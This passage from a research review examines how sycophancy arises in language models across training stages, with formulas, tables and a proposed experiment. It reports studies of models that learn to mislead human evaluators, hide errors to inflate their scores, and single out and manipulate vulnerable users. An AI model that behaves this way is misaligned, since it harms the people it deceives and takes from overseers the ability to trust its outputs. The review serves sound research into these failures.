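or zero if that is negative. With the constant gap of 0.5, the penalty is 0.5 at any training pressure. With the few very high-scoring answers, it is zero at β = 0.5, 0.07 at β = 1 and 0.86 at β = 2, so a penalty that was adequate for light training can be far too small for heavy training. They prove that this correction changes the trained policy as little as possible, but they haven't tried it out. The developer needs a reliable way to detect agreement during training, and has to know which users are wrong. Even then, the correction only holds agreement at its starting level, and the starting model may already agree too much.

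### What models do before preference training

The starting model in these formulas has usually already been through pretraining and supervised fine-tuning (tuning on written answers). In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) tested for sycophancy at each stage of training, using 13 checkpoints (saved versions of a model) from five lineages, each running from a pretrained *base model* to a released assistant. Some lineages used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy on preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model.

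In their first test, Yao and colleagues put a sentence such as "I think the answer is B" before a multiple-choice question that the model gets right unaided. They measured the model's *lead*, the log-odds of its own answer over B, and the *push*, the amount by which the sentence reduces that lead. If the model gives its own answer a probability of 80 per cent and B 10 per cent, the lead is about 2.1, and a push of 1.5 doesn't change the answer.

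Every base model already moved towards the suggested answer, and base models responded to different speakers in much the same order as their descendants did. Of 200 comparisons, such as a professor against a stranger who is nearly always wrong, 196 went the same way before and after post-training (everything that follows pretraining). Post-training multiplied the typical lead by about two to twenty, so released models changed their answers less often even though they were pushed no less. In *Decomposing Factual Sycophancy in Language Models*, De Marez, De Bruyne and Daelemans (2026) compared base and instruction-tuned models from six families, and Yao and colleagues summarise their result in the same way, as greater firmness without greater resistance to the push.

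Part of this effect has little to do with deference. A sentence that mentioned B as one of the options had between half and all of the effect of a professor's endorsement. Base models also gave the opinion of the stranger who is nearly always wrong about as much weight as a bare mention, although it should count for less.

In the second test, the model answered a question and the user replied, "Are you sure? I don't think that's right." The three base models that could be tested gave up at most 20 per cent of their correct answers at nearly every level of certainty. Every post-trained checkpoint gave up more than its base model at every level. Released models gave up over half of their least certain correct answers and between 6 and 52 per cent of their most certain ones. When the user named an alternative answer in the reply, post-trained models switched to it on 61 to 100 per cent of questions,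 compared with 12 to 52 per cent when the same sentence came before the question.

Most of this willingness to give way arose in post-training. A reward fitted to raters' preferences can amplify it, but these models had already learned it by the end of supervised fine-tuning. In the Tülu-3 lineage, it was highest at that stage, and DPO reduced it. In OLMo-2, it increased at each later stage. The OLMo-2 base model provided no comparison because it stopped answering with a letter in the second turn.

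### Why other studies disagree

Researchers disagreed about the origin of sycophancy long before the 2026 studies. According to Yao and colleagues, Perez and others found in 2022 that large pretrained models already agreed with users' opinions, and that reinforcement learning on human feedback neither increased nor removed this tendency. A year later, the blogger nostalgebraist repeated one of the tests on OpenAI's base models and found little or no sycophancy. The 2026 studies also disagree, partly because they put different kinds of pressure on the models.

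Gupta, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases*, tested models with misleading cues such as a casual hint, a wrongly labelled example or an invented earlier reply. Base models generally gave way to these cues much less than tuned ones did, which agrees with Yao and colleagues' conversational result. By contrast, Yao and colleagues cite a study by Genadi and others in which small base models abandoned their answers about half the time when a user merely challenged them.

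*The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (Huang and Cai, 2026), a much larger study, also found that base models defer to users. It followed 741 checkpoints from 30 lineages, mostly on moral questions. In one question, the narrator puts peanuts instead of chocolate chips in cookies for a friend with a deadly nut allergy. In most lineages, models both followed a user's opinion and abandoned an earlier verdict before post-training began. The effect of an opposing opinion typically changed by about 11 percentage points between base model and release, rising in some lineages and falling in others.

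Huang and Cai's results may differ from those of Yao and colleagues partly because of method. Huang and Cai wrote the model's first verdict themselves and tested both possible verdicts, so the model often started from a verdict it would not have given. Yao and colleagues counted only cases where the model itself had answered correctly. Instability in the model's verdicts is a less likely explanation, because Huang and Cai subtracted the changes that followed a neutral remark.

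Base models can also be trained on very different data before any post-training. In OLMo-3 7B, the effect of an opposing opinion jumped from 24 to 59 percentage points within 2,000 training steps, when its developers added instruction-like material late in pretraining. In Apertus, another open model, the effect stayed low until supervised fine-tuning, then rose from 10 to 27 points. Two base models may therefore differ mainly in how many examples of obliging assistants each was trained on.

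In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) gave three open models three sycophancy tests at each stage of training. The base models abandoned correct answers 59 to 78 per cent of the time. However, the user's objections escalated from a simple challenge to claims of authority, justifications and citations, and giving some weight to an argument is more reasonable than giving way to "Are you sure?". After supervised fine-tuning, sycophancy scores were already at least 92 per cent of their level after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points.

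When a model already agrees with users most of the time, the effect of preference training looks small in percentage points because there is little room for an increase. In the test of political and philosophical opinions, Tülu-3 agreed with users 84.8 per cent of the time before DPO and 92.0 per cent after it. That is a rise of about 0.72 in log-odds, which would take a model from 20 per cent agreement to 34. The conversion is rough because the rates are averages over many prompts.

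Three of the four increases came from OLMo 3, whose score rose on every test. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) also reports that sycophancy in OLMo-3-7B emerges at the DPO stage. Six other training methods that contrast preferred with rejected answers produced at least as much sycophancy. Removing up to 60,000 training examples that seemed most responsible had only weak effects. The paper proposes that agreement can pass from a teacher model to its student through data unrelated to agreement. If so, preference training can make a model more sycophantic even when no rater prefers agreement, and rater bias would not explain that increase.

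Human preferences can also enter a model through its fine-tuning data. Yang and colleagues point out that many of the written answers came from other companies' models, which had already gone through preference training. Sycophancy that appears at the supervised stage may therefore be copied from an earlier model, where human raters rewarded it. Comparing the training stages of one model shows when the sycophancy appears, but not whether it came from another model.

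The earliest traces of sycophancy come from a study of models' internal activity. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) extracted patterns associated with sycophancy from early pretraining checkpoints and added them to the released OLMo-3-7B-Instruct. The released model's answers became more sycophantic with the pattern from each of five checkpoints between 210 billion and 1.05 trillion tokens, but only two of the increases were statistically significant. A base model can contain such a pattern without often giving sycophantic answers.

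Training can also change which questions a model gives way on, and average scores don't show this. Hermes-3 and Meta's own assistant are both built on the Llama-3.1 8B base model. On the peanut question, an opposing opinion raised Hermes-3's chance of abandoning its verdict from 12 to 94 per cent, but raised the Meta model's chance only from 49 to 60 per cent. Huang and Cai found that in lineages with supervised fine-tuning, that stage determines part of this pattern and DPO determines most of it. For Tülu-3 70B, they listed the fifth of questions on which an opposing opinion had the most effect. A list based on the model's own DPO checkpoint was 90 per cent accurate for the released version, while a list based on a sibling model with the same base was 50 per cent accurate.

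Reward gaps that are positive on some questions and negative on others would produce this pattern of large changes on individual questions and a small change on average. Huang and Cai didn't measure reward gaps, so we don't know whether the questions where DPO increased agreement are those where the preferred answers tended to agree with the user.

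## How checkable answers and more accurate evaluators change what models learn

Raters may like an answer because it agrees with the user and also dislike it because they can see that it is wrong, and these reactions move the reward gap in opposite directions.

Take a prompt with a false premise, such as the one about Zuma. Let s be the reward that an answer gains by agreeing, and u the reward that a correction gains because raters can tell it is right. The reward gap is then s − u, and training changes the log-odds of agreeing by

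β(s − u).

Better checking raises u. Suppose s is 1 and the starting model agrees 20 per cent of the time. Raising u from 0.4 to 1.4 then reduces the share of comparisons in which raters choose the agreeing answer from 65 per cent to 40 per cent.

| Training pressure, β | Agreement with poor checking (u = 0.4) | Agreement with good checking (u = 1.4) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 31% | 14% |
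| 2 | 45% | 10% |
| 4 | 73% | 5% |

Stronger training makes the model more sycophantic in the middle column and less sycophantic in the last one. This predicts a testable interaction between checking and training pressure. The benefit of better checking should grow with training pressure, from 17 percentage points at β = 1 to 69 at β = 4, and the effect of training pressure should change sign where u equals s. In the influence-cost model, checking also matters more when the stakes are higher, but higher stakes never reduce persuasion.

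Training can start to reduce sycophancy before raters catch every error. Suppose raters who miss the error choose the agreeing answer 73 per cent of the time, and those who catch it choose that answer 12 per cent of the time. Raters will then reject the agreeing answer in most comparisons once they catch the error more than 38 per cent of the time. Raising the catch rate from 10 to 30 per cent would slow the rise in sycophancy but not reverse it.

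The model treats u as fixed during training, but a policy can also learn to write wrong answers whose errors are harder to spot, which lowers u.

### Evaluators with three minutes

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested for this effect with human evaluators. In one task, a seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 model chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, could read the story and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the other task, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a model-written program was correct, and could run it on their own tests. Both groups judged outputs from before and after reinforcement learning without knowing which was which.

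Training on questions used one of two reward models. The general one was fitted to votes on the public site Chatbot Arena, and the specific one to judgments of similar arguments. The table's last column covers cases where the models were wrong both before and after training.

| Task and reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general reward | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
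| Questions, specific reward | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programs | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Accuracy hardly improved in any of the three. Under the general reward it fell by 1.8 points, according to *The Policy Cliff* (2025). The evaluators spent slightly longer on the later programs and wrote slightly more tests, so less effort doesn't explain the errors. The later answers contained more convincing invented evidence and fewer contradictions. The later programs were harder to read, and some wrong ones passed every test an evaluator thought of.

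In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll disputed that these results show ordinary training on human preferences teaches models to mislead people. They found that the code for the question task cut the stories so short that 86 to 88 per cent of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward models never received the story. Without this information, a policy can't learn to answer correctly and a reward model can't distinguish right answers from wrong ones, so u, as defined above, was close to zero.

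Wen replied that the human judges in an earlier study hadn't seen the whole story either. Chandna and colleagues answer that those judges had other help in deciding who was right. They also point out that the original model was about 52 per cent accurate before training and 50 per cent after, which is what guessing between two answers would give. When they repeated the training, the model ended up choosing the same letter for about 98 per cent of questions.

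They then gave both the policy and the general reward model the full story, switched to the newer Llama 3.1, and had the policy reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent. When they removed the story but kept the other changes, accuracy was near chance, though it no longer fell as the learned reward rose. The story therefore accounts for most of the gain, but because both models received it, the comparison can't show how much came from a better-informed evaluator.

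The repair covered one of the three setups and included no human evaluators, so it does not show whether people would still approve more wrong answers from the repaired model. The original human judgments remain good evidence that training can make wrong answers more convincing when correctness earns almost no reward, but they are weak evidence about how often this happens in ordinary training, where the evaluator usually sees the material the question is about.

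### Evaluators who see only part of what happened

A reward model without the story is an extreme case of a more general problem, which *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) analyses mathematically. In its model, a human compares sequences of actions but sees only part of each and infers the rest. Training then rewards whatever leads the human to believe things went well. The paper identifies two ways this can go wrong. In *deceptive inflation*, the agent makes its work look better than it is. In *overjustification*, it spends resources proving that its work is good, when the human would have been better off without the proof.

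In one of the paper's examples, an agent installs software while the human sees only a log. A simplified version shows both failures. Suppose an optional component works half the time. The payoff from installing it is 1 if it works and -3 if it fails, so the agent should not install it. The agent can suppress error messages, in which case a failed installation leaves the same empty log as no installation. It can also produce a detailed log of what it did, which reduces the payoff by 0.5. Let p be the probability the human assigns to a hidden failure after seeing an empty log.

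| What the agent does | True value | Expected score, p = 0 | Expected score, p = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves the component alone | 0 | 0 | −2.4 |
| Installs it with errors visible | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Installs it with errors hidden | −1 | 0.5 | −0.7 |
| Leaves it alone and writes a detailed log | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

A trusting human gives the highest score to hiding the errors, which is deceptive inflation. A suspicious human scores the detailed log highest, which is overjustification because the log adds nothing to the work. Leaving the component alone is the best action, but it doesn't get the highest score at either value of p. Suspicion doesn't make it the top-scoring action because an agent that did nothing looks the same as one that hid a failure. A human who could inspect the machine would score every action at its true value, which would eliminate both deceptive inflation and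 overjustification.

In the influence-cost model, the manager could discount the analyst's persuasion correctly because he knew how much to expect. Here, discounting changes which kind of waste occurs. Chandna and colleagues' fix supports the theory's premise that missing information can stop training from improving the work, but they didn't test for either failure separately.

### When some evaluators are easier to sway

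So far, s and u have been averages over raters, but averages can mislead. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams and Carroll (2024) trained language models by reinforcement learning on feedback from simulated users, some of whom gave positive feedback when manipulated. The models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive. Even when only 2 per cent of the users were vulnerable, the models learned to recognise and target them while behaving properly with the rest.

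The formula above produces this pattern when each type of user has its own gap. Suppose s − u is 2 for the vulnerable 2 per cent and −1 for everyone else, β is 2, and the starting model agrees with 20 per cent of false claims. If the model can't tell the users apart, the average gap of −0.94 reduces agreement with all of them. If it can, agreement rises to 93 per cent with vulnerable users and falls to 3 per cent with the others. Overall agreement drops from 20 to 5 per cent, so a developer who looked only at the total would conclude that training had worked. Adding careful raters protects vulnerable users only if those raters also judge the model's conversations with them.

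The users in the experiment were simulated, and real people may be less predictable or give fewer signs of being easy to sway. In later work, Chandna and colleagues, who include one of the researchers behind the simulation, accept that optimising for user feedback has led production systems to mislead people. Their doubts are about feedback from paid annotators, which they consider different in important ways.

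Real preference data also differ widely between groups of raters. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to grade how far answers in three public datasets validated the user, and whether the user's claim deserved it. The paper reports the share of comparisons in which raters preferred the more validating answer minus the share in which they preferred the less validating one. For false or indefensible claims about morals and relationships, this margin was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, where people vote on answers to their own prompts. It was 3.4 points in Anthropic's HH-RLHF data, where paid workers act as users, and −2.3 points in Community Alignment, which has annotators from five countries.

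This ordering fits the conjecture that people who rate answers to their own prompts reward agreement more. However, across all claims the margin was larger in HH-RLHF (10.6 points) than in Chatbot Arena (8.6). The datasets also contain different prompts and answers, so the differences may not come from the raters. Raters also do not clearly become stricter when a claim matters more. Between low-stakes and high-stakes claims, the margin fell from 12.5 to 2.9 points in HH-RLHF but rose from 7.8 to 16.3 in Chatbot Arena.

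Some of this validation is deserved. In both datasets, the margin was about 14 points for valid factual claims, where agreeing is correct. A reward model fitted to these choices may still learn to reward agreement in general, including agreement with false claims.

### Rewards from an answer key

With *verifiable rewards*, a program checks each answer against a key or a set of tests, so a rater's taste doesn't affect the score. On a prompt with a false premise and a known answer, s would be zero and u positive, so stronger training should reduce agreement with the premise. But most opinions have no answer key. If training covers only arithmetic and code, it neither rewards nor punishes agreement with a user's politics, and an already sycophantic model may well stay that way.

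The best controlled comparison comes from Wen and colleagues, who also trained their starting models on a reward for true correctness and showed some of the outputs to evaluators. Accuracy improved, approval rose only slightly or fell, and approval of wrong outputs increased much less than under the imperfect rewards. Evaluators of the question task often said they were unsure, probably because nothing had trained the model to write persuasive arguments. The programming task tests verifiability more cleanly because both of its rewards came from tests. The imperfect reward required a program to pass only the two simplest tests, and it matched the evaluators' judgments fairly well. The correct reward required a program to pass all the tests, 34 on average. When the model was trained on the full set, evaluators became more confident and better calibrated. However, many problem statements in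 this task had been cut short, and there were only ten student evaluators.

Other controlled experiments change s, or the whole gap, and hold checking constant. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a three-billion-parameter Llama model on scores from a language-model judge whose instructions either emphasised or suppressed a value such as empathy or social harmony. After 1,000 steps, emphasis had produced 2.95 percentage points more inappropriate agreement than suppression. This effect is small, given that the researchers chose the 20 values because they were likely to make a judge favour sycophancy. Values picked at random increased agreement in some cases and reduced it in others.

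*Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* reports a larger change. The researchers trained OLMo-3-7B on pairs of answers, one written by a large model and the other by a less sycophantic small one. They did this twice, first with the large model's answers marked as preferred and then with the labels swapped. The starting model gave up 12 per cent of its correct answers when challenged. Training with the original labels raised this to 35 per cent, and training with the swapped labels cut it to 0.6 per cent. The formula correctly predicts that swapping the labels reverses the effect, but it underestimates the fall. It predicts equal and opposite changes in log-odds, which would have left the second model at 3.3 per cent.

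Comparisons between stages of the same model are less informative. OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 both went through supervised fine-tuning, then preference training, then training with verifiable rewards. Yang and colleagues ran their three sycophancy tests after each stage.

| Test | Model | After fine-tuning | After preference training | After verifiable rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives up correct answers | OLMo 3 7B | 60.5% | 63.8% | 67.9% |
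| Gives up correct answers | Tülu 3 8B | 50.9% | 45.1% | 45.7% |
| Matches user's opinion | OLMo 3 7B | 79.6% | 81.8% | 93.5% |
| Matches user's opinion | Tülu 3 8B | 84.8% | 92.0% | 93.5% |
| Gives overly agreeable advice | OLMo 3 7B | 83.9% | 87.9% | 86.8% |
| Gives overly agreeable advice | Tülu 3 8B | 74.5% | 73.7% | 74.0% |

Sycophancy scores rose in five of the six rows during the stage with verifiable rewards, by an average of 2.9 points over all six. Preference training had raised them by an average of 1.7 points. So a checkable reward at the end of training didn't undo sycophancy from earlier stages. The largest increase was on opinions, where OLMo 3 went from 81.8 to 93.5 per cent. An answer key can't cover opinion questions, which explains why the score didn't fall, but something else about the stage must have raised it. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers* measured OLMo-3-7B with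 a different set of challenges and found its sycophancy stable at this stage.

None of these models received verifiable rewards in place of preference training, so the table doesn't show which of the two produces less sycophancy from the same start. Huang and Cai come closer to that comparison with five versions of OLMo-3 7B trained by reinforcement learning directly from the base model. The base model predicted between 33 and 94 per cent of the remaining variation in which questions these versions gave way on. For models that had also gone through fine-tuning and preference training, it predicted at most 15 per cent on similar measures. Reinforcement learning alone therefore left more of the base model's pattern in place, though models trained this way could still give way more or less often than the base model.

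Released models that share a base can differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of the reward. The Instruct and Think versions of OLMo-3 7B come from the same base, but Instruct abandons its verdicts less often than the base does, while Think, which was built to reason before answering, abandons them more often. The two versions differ in their fine-tuning and preference data as well as in their final rewards. Comparing a reasoning model from one company with a chat model from another would be even harder to interpret. A low rate of abandoned verdicts may also reflect the firmness that Yao and colleagues measured rather than resistance to the user.

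### Two ways to make an evaluator more accurate

Studies that vary evaluators' accuracy would test the prediction more directly. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't compare more and less capable evaluators, and they gave all evaluators on a task the same amount of time. They list ways to help evaluators, such as breaking a task into parts, generating tests or having two models debate, but note that most studies of these methods hadn't tried them on subtle, misleading errors.

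Another way to help evaluators is to delay their judgment until they have seen an outcome. *RLHS* (2025) proposes showing them a simulation of what would happen if someone followed the advice before collecting their feedback. In the promotion example, waiting for the outcome also restored the analyst's honest advice. A simulated outcome helps only to the extent that the simulation is accurate, and a policy that can influence the simulation may learn to manipulate it as well as the evaluator.

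None of these experiments separates the effect of giving the evaluator a more accurate signal that the policy can sway from the effect of giving it better knowledge that the policy can't sway. In the influence-cost model, both improve the manager's accuracy equally, but one increases persuasion and the other reduces it. Wen and colleagues varied how much of an answer's correctness the reward covered, and the repair of their question task gave the policy and the evaluator the same extra information.

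An experiment could separate the effects of checkable answers and more accurate evaluators by using questions about long stories, with a wrong guess from the user added to each question. All raters would see the model's answer and its argument, but not the story. One group would also see quotations that the model chose from the story. The other would see notes on the story by an independent reader with no time limit. The researchers would adjust the length of the quotations and notes until both groups preferred answers that agreed with the wrong guess equally often, and less often than raters with neither aid. They would then fit a reward model to each group's choices and train the same starting model against each reward model, at three levels of training pressure. Each reward model would need to see the same quotations or notes as its raters, because information that only the raters had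 couldn't affect how it scored new answers.

Before training, s − u would be the same in both groups, so the simple formula predicts that agreement will also be the same in both groups after training. The influence-cost model predicts more persuasion in the group with quotations, because the policy can learn to choose misleading ones, as Wen and colleagues' model did with fragments of the stories. This difference should grow as training pressure increases. To test this, fresh raters with the same aids would judge the trained models' answers. If approval of wrong answers rose more among raters with quotations, that would show that the policy had learned to sway that signal.

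About 330 questions per group would usually be enough to distinguish 25 per cent agreement from 35 per cent. Training runs also differ by chance, so each condition would need several runs, and these would probably cost more than the raters.
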